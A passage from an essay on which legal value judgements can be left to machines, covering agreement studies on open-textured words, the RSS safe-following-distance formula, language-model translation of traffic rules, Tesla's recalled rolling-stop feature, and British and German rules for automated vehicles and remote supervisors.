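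The partners agreed poorly at first, with an average score of 0.24, where chance alone would give 0. Each student then saw her partner's list and said which words she accepted. The average rose to 0.70, though two of the ten pairs stayed below 0.5.

The researchers take the second figure as evidence that lawyers can agree about open texture. It could also mean that people readily accept a word someone else suggests. Partners went from agreeing on 134 words to agreeing on 601, so most of the agreement was about words that at least one partner had not listed when working alone. The researchers tried to rule out careless agreement by checking that students cited the four questions in similar proportions in both rounds. But students who simply went along with their partners could have cited plausible reasons in much the same proportions.

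The students also rated how open-textured each word was, from 1 to 5. In the second round, partners who agreed that a word was open-textured gave it ratings that differed by 1.26 points on average, which the researchers consider small. Two people who picked ratings at random, with all five equally likely, would differ by 1.6 points on average, so the students did only moderately better than chance. This evidence suggests that a limit that let machines handle slightly open-textured words but not very open-textured ones would be hard to apply.

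How much of the law a limit covered would also depend on whose doubts about the wording were counted. The researchers found open texture in 48 per cent of the GDPR's clauses when they counted only words that both partners had listed independently, and in 74.8 per cent when they counted every word that any student had listed. The choice of counting method would therefore move more than a quarter of the clauses from machines to people.

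Agreement was higher for clauses than for words. Before the main experiment, two of the researchers and two other students had made a separate list, in which they marked 59.9 per cent of the clauses in the four texts as open-textured. The final list from the 20 students marked 65.9 per cent, and agreement between the two lists on individual clauses was 0.75. This is somewhat encouraging, because a legislature would probably sort clauses and could ask a small committee to do it. However, a clause counts as open-textured if it contains even one open-textured word, so the same clause can appear on both lists because of different words.

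The study is only indirect evidence about a limit on value judgements. The researchers chose laws they expected to be full of open-textured words, and their participants were students rather than officials. They also used "open texture" to cover ambiguity and vagueness as well as contested values, so "periodically" could count alongside "justice", even though deciding whether "periodically" means monthly requires no judgement about fairness. The students tended to give value-laden words the highest rating, which suggests that a list restricted to those words might produce better agreement, but the researchers did not test this.

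### Wording as the boundary

In *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*, the Czech scholar Krištofík (2024) returns to the question of what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, to which McCarthy's answer was "Nothing". Krištofík proposes that indeterminate language marks the areas of law that are unsuitable for automation, because legislators use such language to require a value judgement from whoever applies the law. Since this is a claim about what legislators want, better technology would not refute it.

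An advantage of Krištofík's approach over section 35a is that a person would decide the student's application, because "particular hardship" is indeterminate whether or not a court reviews it in full. A legislature could also use the approach deliberately, by writing "below 1,000 euros a month" where a machine may decide and "hardship" where a person must.

Krištofík adopts the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between three kinds of indeterminacy in language. A word may be ambiguous, as "bank" is between a financial institution and the side of a river. It may be vague, as "blue" is for some shades. Or it may be contestable, as "democracy" is, because people with different values understand it differently. Only contestable words plainly call for a value judgement. Someone reading a banking regulation, for example, almost certainly doesn't need one to tell which sense of "bank" is meant.

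In a footnote, Krištofík mentions the more extreme view that a judge relies on her own values whenever she settles a vague case. If that were true, automated systems could apply little more than precise terms such as speed limits and dates, because nearly every general word has doubtful cases. He also acknowledges that legislators sometimes choose vague words because they could not agree on precise ones. He answers that whoever applies the law must still exercise judgement, whatever the reason for the wording. That is true, but such disagreement weakens the claim that the legislature's purpose was to demand a value judgement.

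Clear wording is not a reliable sign that a rule can be applied without evaluation, either. Switzerland's highest court had to decide whether a driver who unbuckled and rebuckled his seat belt while stopped at a red light had done so "while driving". It held that he had. In Texas, a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant got a ticket for using a lane reserved for cars with at least two people. She argued that her unborn child counted, now that the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Before these cases, most people would probably have said that a machine could apply both rules. A camera can count the people in a car, but it could not have detected that the Texas ticket would raise a dispute about abortion.

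Wording would therefore work better as a presumption than as a fixed boundary. A machine could apply rules with determinate wording until someone raised a doubt, and a person would then take over, much as German authorities must hand a case to a person when it has important unforeseen facts. This depends on people being willing and able to object, and many would pay a fine rather than contest it.

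### Letting the machine list and the person choose

A common compromise is for the machine to list the possible readings and a person to choose between them. This fits a descriptive limit well, and it would avoid having to sort all the legislation in advance, because a person would choose whenever the machine found more than one reading.

Before a system can list the interpretations of a rule, it has to notice that there is more than one. A system reading the Swiss seat-belt rule might have treated "while driving" as clear and offered no list. The Maastricht researchers make a similar point about coding legislation. A programmer could encode several interpretations of a clause and let the user pick, but someone first has to identify which clauses need this.

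The list can also steer the choice, as can any machine that frames a judge's question. If it omits "anything fast enough to injure someone", the magistrate may never think of that reading, which would have let her fine fast riders and spare slow ones. Showing how often judges adopt each reading comes close to recommending the most popular one. Even without figures, the order of the list can favor the reading that comes first.

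How much this matters depends on whether people who review a machine's suggestions think for themselves. Most research on that question concerns predictions about defendants, which are simpler than lists of readings, so it is only a rough guide.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and colleagues (2024) had members of the public judge a series of fictional defendants with advice, some of it wrong, from what they believed was an AI system. Participants made more mistakes when the advice was wrong, especially if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Judges might resist bad advice better, but the effect of timing suggests a simple precaution. The magistrate could write down how she reads the rule before she opens the machine's list, although this would use up some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

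*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies felony sentencing in Virginia after the state gave judges a score predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The scores influenced sentences, but judges did not always follow them and seemed to use them less over time. Judges also remained lenient with young offenders, who had high scores because young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency with a long-standing view that young people are less to blame for their actions.

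These judges were making mistakes about young offenders if the only aim was to prevent crime, but they were correcting the machine if punishment should also depend on blame. A descriptive limit reserves questions about blame for people. Researchers cannot distinguish such corrections from mistakes if they measure only whether reviewers make predictions more accurate.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined US bail decisions and found that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Bail is a favourable test for an algorithm because much of the decision is a prediction about whether the defendant will turn up in court or offend again. But some judges may have released people for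 other reasons, such as a defendant's sick mother, and this affects how to read the finding.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, analyses a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. This suggests that giving a judge such recommendations doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both, though one judge may not be typical.

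Officials may be no more likely to defer to machines than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a person. The civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms, because their experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases.

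None of these experiments tested a judge who had to choose between readings of a statute. A list of readings might encourage more thought than a single score, because it shows that there is a choice to make. It might also be harder to check, because nothing on it would show that a reading was missing. Researchers could test this by giving magistrates the scooter case with a complete list, a list that omits the best reading, or no list, and counting how many find the missing reading themselves. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume that a person who makes the final choice has also made the value judgement.

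## Value judgements made before an autonomous vehicle drives

A magistrate can take a week to decide whether a scooter is a vehicle. But an autonomous vehicle, which drives without needing a person's attention, may have less than a second to decide whether it is too close to the car in front. Davis doubts that people could check a car's algorithms for bias in real time, and says that doing so would seem to defeat the purpose of making the car autonomous. So if a traffic rule calls for a value judgement, either people make it before the car is on the road (a design-time judgement), or the car or a remote assistant makes it during the journey (a run-time judgement).

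The duty to keep a safe distance is a good test of how much people can decide in advance. It applies to nearly every driver, its wording is vague, and engineers have developed a formula that expresses it in metres.

### Regulations for cars and duties for drivers

Two bodies of law have traditionally governed cars. Technical regulations cover how manufacturers build them, such as how well the brakes must work, while traffic law covers how drivers behave. An inspector can confirm that the brakes stop a car within a certain distance without considering whether anyone will use them in time, because that is the driver's job. When software takes over that job, a car could pass every test of its parts and still follow other cars too closely.

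Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe this gap as the difference between functional and nominal safety. A car is functionally safe if its hardware and software work as intended, and nominally safe if the intended driving is sensible. They worked for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and wrote that the most functionally safe car in the world could still crash into everything because of bad logic. At the time, the industry had a detailed standard for functional safety but none for nominal safety.

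Standards bodies have since filled part of the gap, and Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) review their work in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. The international standard ISO 21448 requires developers to look for dangerous shortcomings in the behaviour they have specified, but gives no guidance on how to specify it. According to an ISO technical report, some traffic rules, such as the meaning of a stop sign, may apply directly, while developers may have to interpret others. A 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE lists the minimum assumptions a car should make about how other road users move, and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them.

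Traffic law still applies to "drivers", and lawyers disagree about whether the driver of an autonomous car is the person in the front seat, the manufacturer or the car. The answer matters a great deal after a crash but less to the designer, who has to make the car drive lawfully regardless of who would be held responsible.

### How much of traffic law needs interpreting

Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, searched the Dutch traffic rules for features that are hard to program and found fewer than one might expect. The legislation is short and fairly stable, and it rarely mentions what a driver was thinking. It is also precise, because strangers who meet at a junction need to know at once who goes first.

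The Dutch rules often conflict, but other rules usually determine which one takes priority. If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts. A police officer's instructions override signs and ordinary rules. The legislation left at least one conflict open, which the Dutch Supreme Court settled in 2002 by holding that a driver carrying out a special manoeuvre, such as reversing, must give way regardless of the other priority rules. Programmers can write all of this into a program, including explicit exceptions. For example, drivers must keep right unless they are in a motorway traffic jam or an officer tells them otherwise.

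Other provisions need more than a list. Drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty, and must not cut across military columns or motorised funeral processions. A car has to recognise these things before it can obey. Prakken cites a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels, so it could not have recognised a police officer waving at traffic to stop. That is a factual problem, which better sensors and software can solve. Words such as "emergency" and "unnecessary noise" pose a different problem, because a car could perceive everything around it perfectly and still be unable to determine whether a noise was necessary. Prakken takes even "keep right as much as possible" to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, since a car that kept as far right as physically possible would scrape along the kerb.

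The vaguest Dutch provision forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or to impede traffic. It covers bad driving that no specific rule addresses, and it makes an exception to the specific rules when following them would be dangerous or obstructive. Its two aims can conflict, since the surest way to avoid endangering anyone is to drive very slowly. Prakken describes a Google car that Californian police stopped for doing 24 miles an hour in a 35 zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 for safety. California bans driving so slowly that it impedes "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless safety requires it. Google's engineers made a value judgement when they chose extra caution, and they had apparently weighed safety against delay differently from the police officer.

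Dutch liability law, by contrast, gives owners a financial reason to want a car designed to allow for other people's mistakes. If a car injures a cyclist or pedestrian, its owner must pay unless he proves *force majeure*, which courts seldom accept, and almost never when the victim is under 14. One Dutch court observed that unlit bicycles are common in Amsterdam after dark, so how carefully a car should drive could depend partly on how often local road users break the rules.

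### Three ways to make a car obey

Prakken compares three ways of designing a law-abiding car, and each of them puts the value judgements in a different place.

He uses "regimentation" to mean building the car so that it cannot misbehave. Engineers decide beforehand how close it may come to the car in front, and it never goes closer. That decision is the value judgement, so the car only has to measure the distance as it drives. The weakness of this approach is that designers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet.

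In the reasoning approach, the car uses a formal version of the law to work out whether a manoeuvre is legal. Logic works well for exceptions and priorities that someone has programmed in, but the car cannot use it to recognise that an unusual situation calls for a new exception, or to decide what counts as causing danger. Prakken considered having cars learn this from court decisions but rejected the idea, because a program would need many cases, a known and stable set of relevant factors, and few contradictions. Dutch accident law has none of these.

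The third approach is training, in which the car practises in a wide range of situations until it drives acceptably. Nobody has to write down a safe following distance, so the value judgement is harder to find. A car trained on ordinary drivers would presumably follow other cars as closely as they do. Its model of their driving would be accurate, but whoever chose the training examples would have decided, perhaps without noticing, that their driving is good enough.

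Testing is the only way to check a trained car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this is hopeless for rare accidents. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. A car with that rate would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million hours without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length proves little. They also assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which is a guess about how much risk people will accept from a machine. Demonstrating that level of safety would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and the testing would have to start again whenever someone changed the software.

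Prakken concludes that all three approaches need a formal statement of traffic law, because even a trained car's behaviour has to be checked against a standard. For vague terms, however, he suggests that "the full legal meaning does not need to be specified" and that the car needs only a policy that keeps it within the law. A maker who doesn't know whether the courts would require a distance of 40 metres or 60 can choose 70. This is sensible where the law sets only one boundary, but on a busy road a car that stays well clear of one boundary may cross the other, as Google's did.

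### A safe distance in metres

The Dutch regulations require a driver to always be able to stop "within the distance that he can see to be clear". Other countries word the duty differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the more general duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when doing things that could harm others. They describe their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as "an interpretation" of that duty.

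Imagine two cars in a single lane. The one in front suddenly brakes hard. The one behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes until it stops. The gap is safe if the rear car stops without touching the front one. The smallest such gap is:

d = v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

If the result is below zero, the required gap is zero.

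| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car | To be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| t | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Least braking the rear car will apply after the response time | 4 or 6 m/s² |
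| b_max | Hardest braking the rear car allows for in the front car | 8 m/s² |

Suppose two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour). During the one-second response time, the rear car covers 21.5 metres and speeds up to 23 metres a second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 66.1 metres to stop, for a total of 87.6 metres. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres, so the rear car must start at least 62.6 metres behind it. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 44.1 metres after the response time, and the safe gap shrinks to 40.6 metres.

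Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds in this way whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The gap must shrink to the calculated minimum before any collision, and that minimum by definition leaves just enough room to respond and stop. The same argument applies each time the gap gets too small.

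All of this is descriptive. Given the seven definitions, the answer is 62.6 metres regardless of anyone's preferences, and a computer can work it out many times a second. But the formula gives 63 metres or 41 metres depending on one number that somebody has to choose.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The first choice is whether to subtract the last term, the front car's braking distance of 25 metres. On a literal reading of the Dutch rule, road occupied by another car is not clear, so the rear car should be able to stop within the gap it can see, which would have to be 87.6 metres. The formula gives the same figure if b_max is infinite, meaning the front car could stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because normal traffic could not flow. They are probably right that few people drive that way. But a car that hits a fallen tree does stop almost dead, and anyone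 who subtracts the 25 metres accepts that risk to keep traffic moving.

Designers have to choose how hard the rear car should expect the front car to brake. If they choose 8 m/s², with b_min at 6, and the front car brakes at 10, the front car stops in 20 metres instead of the expected 25. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 28 kilometres an hour. Researchers can measure how often cars brake that hard, but designers cannot determine from those measurements how rare such braking must be before they may ignore it.

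The choice of b_min also affects the people inside the car. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines it as the maximum comfortable braking rate, but what counts as comfortable presumably differs between, for example, a standing bus passenger and a rally driver. Harder braking also gives the driver behind less time to react, but a higher b_min lets more people use the road. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,060 cars an hour with b_min at 4 and about 1,580 with b_min at 6. How much discomfort or risk the extra 520 cars an hour are worth is a value judgement that physics cannot settle.

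Engineers can sometimes avoid such a trade-off. If they prevent the car from accelerating during the response time, a falls to zero and the safe gap with b_min at 4 drops from 62.6 metres to 45, without anyone having to brake harder. A shorter response time also shortens the gap. These improvements ease the conflict between safety and traffic flow, but some choice about braking remains.

A designer cannot avoid the choice by copying what people already think. Drivers commonly learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 40 metres at this speed, almost exactly the gap when b_min is 6. The two-second rule is useful evidence of what people take the duty to require. But people devised it for human drivers, who react more slowly than a computer and cannot measure 40 metres by eye, so it leaves open whether machines should keep to the same gap or do better.

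Some of the value judgements in RSS are in its structure rather than its parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an interpretation of the law that fits how people understand it, produces useful driving and lets engineers prove that a car complies. To keep driving useful, they rejected a reading under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. They said this would be over-cautious for most societies and would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the RSS rules in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

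The third aim affects the content of the duty less obviously. A court might well think that a driver with an empty road ahead should speed up a little if another driver is approaching fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that adding this duty could produce contradictions, because the same driver may also have to brake for a car in front, and that resolving them would take more computation and a different kind of proof. These are good engineering reasons against adding the duty, but a judge would not normally give them when deciding what careful driving requires.

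They argue that the choice of parameters belongs to regulators rather than to them, because the parameters determine what drivers may assume about each other. They also argue that the values should differ for ice or rain, and for human and robotic drivers.

### Asking a language model to translate the rules

Until recently, people had to translate traffic rules by hand into formulas that a computer could check. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) did this for dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, where they called traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They used linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before, after or until something else. *TR2MTL* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to translate the rules into a related logic that can also express time limits. The system uses a ready-made model because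 training one for the task would have required a large collection of rules paired with formulas, and people who can write the formulas are expensive to hire.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) note in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* that TR2MTL reported strong accuracy but kept a person involved. They wanted to do without one, so they told GPT-4.1 to translate rules in four stages into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The model first identifies who is doing what, under which conditions, and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it. Next it describes the scene, including facts the rule leaves out, such as that traffic on the other side of the line is oncoming. Then it writes the logical rule, and finally it puts everything in a standard format with a short explanation.

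Zin and colleagues tested the four-stage method on 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. It translated 15 correctly. They compared it with two simpler prompts, each containing 19 worked examples. The prompt that started from the ordinary wording got 12 right, and the one that started from a simplified, semi-formal English got 11 right.

The ranking is not very secure because so few rules were tested. The four-stage method and the ordinary-wording prompt had different results on only five rules, and the four-stage method did better on four of them, which could easily be luck. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They did not connect the narrowness with the ban. An error rate of one in four is far too high to use the output in a car unchecked, though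 GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models may well do better.

Better translation would not remove the value judgements. One rule that the four-stage method translated correctly allows a driver to overtake without touching the line if he keeps "a sufficient distance" from other road users. Zin and colleagues counted a translation as correct if it ran and was faithful to the rule, so a correct translation of a vague rule is also vague. They report that the model often wrote conditions such as "safe_distance" without specifying a distance. A car can't use that condition until someone supplies a number, or a formula with the parameters filled in.

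Their claim that language models cannot set such thresholds without outside knowledge or policy directives seems too strong. When Patel and colleagues asked chatbots for reasonable quantities, the chatbots readily gave numbers, and a model asked for a safe following distance would almost certainly give one too. But nobody would have authorised that number. If the prompt had demanded code that was ready to run, the model might have written in 40 metres, and a programmer checking the logic might not have realised that the model's number determined how careful a driver must be. Under a limit to descriptive interpretation, the empty condition would be the better result, because it shows people that they still have to choose the threshold.

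The test rules were also easier than raw legislation, because judges had already done much of the interpreting. One rule allows a properly stored load to stick out over the line if keeping it inside the line would endanger traffic on the right and letting it stick out would not endanger oncoming traffic. The four-stage method translated this rule correctly, but a court had already weighed the two dangers against each other.

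### Engineers and their lawyers

If regulators have not set the numbers that the software needs, engineers will. Salem and colleagues argue that translating traffic rules directly into formulas hides these choices. The rules are deliberately vague, and a formula that replaces "safe" with a figure contains assumptions that a later reader cannot see. In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. Its passengers may want it to stop only if it would otherwise hit someone, while pedestrians may want it to slow down early. An adult standing a few metres from the crossing will probably wait, but a child may step out believing that she has right of way. The developers have to decide what to assume. Salem and colleagues propose recording each assumption with its legal or other source, so that people can find and challenge it. This would not make the assumptions right, but it would keep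 readers from mistaking them for facts about traffic law.

Davis thinks the manufacturer's lawyers should judge for themselves whether a 41-metre gap is lawful, and not just tell the company that it carries, say, a 20 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit. Deciding whether the gap is lawful may take moral judgement. Davis's reason is that a later court case would be a poor check on the lawyers' advice, partly because it may be hard to find out why a car did what it did.

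He supports this with *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1981 decision by a California appeal court. Ford's design of the Pinto, including the position of its fuel tank, made injuries unusually likely in rear-end collisions. An injured motorist sought punitive damages, which required proof of malice. Ford replied that it had not wanted to hurt anybody. The court held that malice included "callous and conscious disregard of public safety", and that a manufacturer could show such disregard by treating compensation as a cost of doing business instead of fixing a defect. On one reading, which Davis favours, the court meant that a company must obey safety law and not merely budget for breaking it.

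Davis admits that the case cannot prove his point. A company that sees compensation as a cost could see punitive damages as a larger cost, and a court's statement that people ought to obey the law doesn't show that they have a moral duty to. He still finds it suggestive that the court used a word as moral as "malice".

*Grimshaw* is also less useful for judging a safe distance than a fuel tank. Every choice of b_min and b_max allows some injuries to keep traffic moving, so accepting them can't by itself be callous. Davis notes that punitive damages also require an underlying breach of the law. The lawyer must therefore first decide whether 41 metres is reasonable care, and *Grimshaw* provides no method for deciding that.

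Davis does show fairly well that a prediction of liability is a bad substitute for that decision. Compensation includes lost income, so a car programmed to minimise its maker's expected liability would tend to protect high earners and people in expensive vehicles. It could, for example, leave a longer gap behind a new Mercedes than behind an old Fiat. That would be hard to defend as an interpretation of reasonable care, even if every prediction behind it were accurate.

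It is less clear that the decision belongs to lawyers. They know the cases, but they have no special authority to decide how much delay is worth how much danger. If managers or a regulator made that judgement openly, lawyers could advise on whether it was lawful. Their own moral judgement would matter most where nobody else had made one, which may be quite often.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Even programming a car to respond to a stop sign can involve a value judgement. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which a driver had to supervise, could roll through junctions with stop signs on every approach. It did so at up to 5.6 miles an hour, and only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough and none of the roads had a speed limit above 30 miles an hour. Tesla said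 it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. After meeting the federal road safety regulator, it disabled the feature with a software update.

People at Tesla had read the sign correctly and decided that under certain conditions the car need not obey it, presumably because many human drivers don't. Prakken would not rule out every decision of this kind, because he thinks autonomous cars should be guided by rules rather than governed by them. Some illegal driving is socially acceptable, such as keeping up with traffic that is moving slightly over the speed limit. But a police officer who ignores one slow roll through an empty junction has seen the junction and is using discretion the law gives her. Tesla had no such discretion, and it granted the exception in advance to tens of thousands of cars.

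People made the value judgement, and the software only checked whether the conditions they set were met, so a ban on normative interpretation by machines would not have prevented this. To prevent it, a regulator has to review what people put into the software.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has tried to set up such a review. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally by itself. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so Parliament did not require perfect compliance. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. These rules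 close much of the gap between technical regulation and the duties of drivers.

The Act also requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles for assessing vehicles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The government called for evidence on the statement in June 2025. At the time, it planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

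The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which is whether someone drove below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Magistrates apply that test to one piece of driving after the event, whereas the transport secretary has to apply the new one to a whole fleet in advance. The transport secretary will probably want statistics, but someone must decide which drivers count as careful and competent before accident records can provide them.

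Suppose 1,000 drivers have 100 crashes a year. Fifty who sometimes drive drunk have 20 of the crashes, 250 who habitually speed have 40, and the other 700 have the remaining 40. The average is 10 crashes per 100 drivers. Leaving out the drunk drivers reduces it to 8.4, and leaving out the speeders as well reduces it to 5.7. A fleet with seven crashes per 100 cars would be safer than careful and competent drivers if that group excludes only the drunk drivers, but more dangerous if it also excludes the speeders. The transport secretary would have to decide whether a person who habitually speeds can be a careful driver.

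Having a minister who answers to Parliament decide that is better than leaving it to whoever writes the software. But an overall level of safety does not settle how a car should behave in each situation. A fleet might reach the required level by avoiding crashes caused by drunk, distracted or sleeping drivers, even if its cars followed too closely. Unless the principles specifically covered following distance, someone at the company would still choose between 4 and 6.

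## Value judgements that arise on the road

A company can choose its cars' following distance years before anyone rides in them, but it can't foresee everything that will happen on a road. Sometimes obeying a traffic rule would do more harm than good, and a sensible human driver would ignore it. Much more rarely, a car can't avoid a crash and can only influence who gets hurt.

### Good reasons to cross a solid line

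Suppose a wardrobe falls off a lorry and blocks one lane of a two-lane road. A solid white line, which drivers may not normally cross, runs down the middle. Most drivers would wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and go round the wardrobe, and few police officers would mind. Or suppose an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a car in a narrow street, and the car can let it through only by mounting the kerb.

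These drivers may not be breaking the law. Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, distinguish violating a rule from acting under an exception to it. They argue that the principles behind a rule limit how far it applies, even where the text mentions no exception. People who depart from a rule therefore often believe that the law, as they read it, allows them to. If the driver reasons that the line is there to prevent head-on collisions and that nobody is coming, she is interpreting the law normatively, within a few seconds, when she concludes that the ban ought not to cover her.

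Ceci and Bianculli also complain that research on law and AI has mostly modelled the judge, who looks back at a finished case, and neglected the person who has to act. A judge can find out whether anything was coming round the bend, but a driver or an autonomous car has to decide without knowing. They warn that a system that cannot represent why someone might break a rule will treat every breach alike, so it could not distinguish driving around a wardrobe in the road from reckless overtaking.

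A car that meets the wardrobe or the ambulance could respond in four ways.

| Response | Who interprets the rule | Time available | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car decides | The software, using what it learned in training | A fraction of a second is enough | It copies bad driving or makes an exception nobody would accept |
| The car asks a remote worker | The worker, using the car's cameras and data | Seconds or minutes, usually with the car standing still | The answer is wrong or late, or the connection fails |
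| The car follows a listed exception | The people who wrote the list | Weeks or months beforehand, and an instant on the road | The list leaves out the case or describes it too broadly |
| The car stops | Whoever made stopping the default | As long as the obstruction lasts | The car becomes an obstruction itself |

### Letting the car decide

The German legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, suggests that a car could learn to make exceptions by observing people. It might learn to cross a solid line to get round a piece of dropped cargo, or to line up with the cars around it when they open a corridor for an ambulance, even if they have opened it in the wrong place. In that case, a car that took the legally correct position would block the ambulance.

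But she points out that road users have no authority to change traffic law, and that a car that simply imitated them would also learn to speed. She would therefore require people to supervise the learning and label which driving is acceptable. They would also have to be able to state and justify every exception the car had learned, such as crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle when this endangers nobody. She would rule out any learning method that cannot yet explain its results.

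These conditions are demanding, and a car that steers by one large neural network would probably not meet them. If engineers did meet them, the car would hardly be deciding for itself any more, because people would have examined and approved the exception it proposed.

Even when an approved exception lets the car cross the line, somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable, because crossing always carries some. Suppose the car needs six seconds in the opposite lane to pass the wardrobe and can see 150 metres of empty road. An oncoming car doing 72 kilometres an hour would cover 120 metres in that time, which leaves a small margin. At 90 kilometres an hour, it would cover all 150. The automated car can calculate these distances, but somebody has to decide whether it should allow for drivers who speed.

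### Asking a person

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving provides for remote assistance. Under the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), section 1e of the Road Traffic Act covers a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law. The car must enter a "minimal-risk condition", which normally means stopping somewhere safe. It then suggests manoeuvres and sends data about the scene to a "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve one. The supervisor must be human but may oversee several cars and need not watch any of them continuously.

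The bill's explanatory notes discuss a case much like the wardrobe, a stationary obstacle on a road with a solid line, as well as a traffic light stuck on red and a car that has stopped on the hard shoulder but could drive slowly to the next lay-by to let its passengers out. The drafters expected the car to be safely at a standstill in such cases, so the supervisor would have time to think. They excluded sudden problems in moving traffic, which the car has to handle alone. The ambulance case is probably one of these sudden problems, since a crew on its way to a heart attack cannot wait for the supervisor to study a camera image.

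In this division of labour, the supervisor judges whether the car may depart from the rule, but the car must refuse any prescribed manoeuvre that would endanger people and return to its minimal-risk condition. This veto sensibly protects against a tired or careless supervisor, but it also gives the car the final decision on what counts as danger. Because every manoeuvre carries some risk, that decision is not purely factual. A strict limit to descriptive interpretation would forbid the veto, or at least require people to define "danger" for the car in advance.

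The bill also requires the car's keeper to record when supervisors release manoeuvres, whereas nobody keeps such records of human drivers who cross solid lines. An authority could use these records to check whether supervisors approve nearly everything, as people who review a machine's suggestions may be tempted to do.

Remote assistance works worst when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, but some still sent requests for confirmation to remote workers. According to the company, there were so many requests that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Each request was easy to answer, and a listed exception could have covered most of them.

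### Listing exceptions, or stopping

Listing exceptions in advance leaves the judgement to people who have time to make it. For example, a regulator could let a car cross a solid line to pass a stationary obstruction if it can see a certain length of empty road. The car would then only have to check the facts. Some manufacturers have written their own exceptions. Von Ungern-Sternberg mentions that Google apparently programmed its car to exceed the speed limit by up to 16 kilometres an hour where this made an accident less likely.

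The exceptions are hard to describe. A rule that lets a car overtake anything stationary that blocks its lane would also let it overtake a queue at a level crossing, which it should not do. A rule that lets a car mount the kerb for an ambulance only when the pavement is empty would not help if a man were standing there who could easily step aside.

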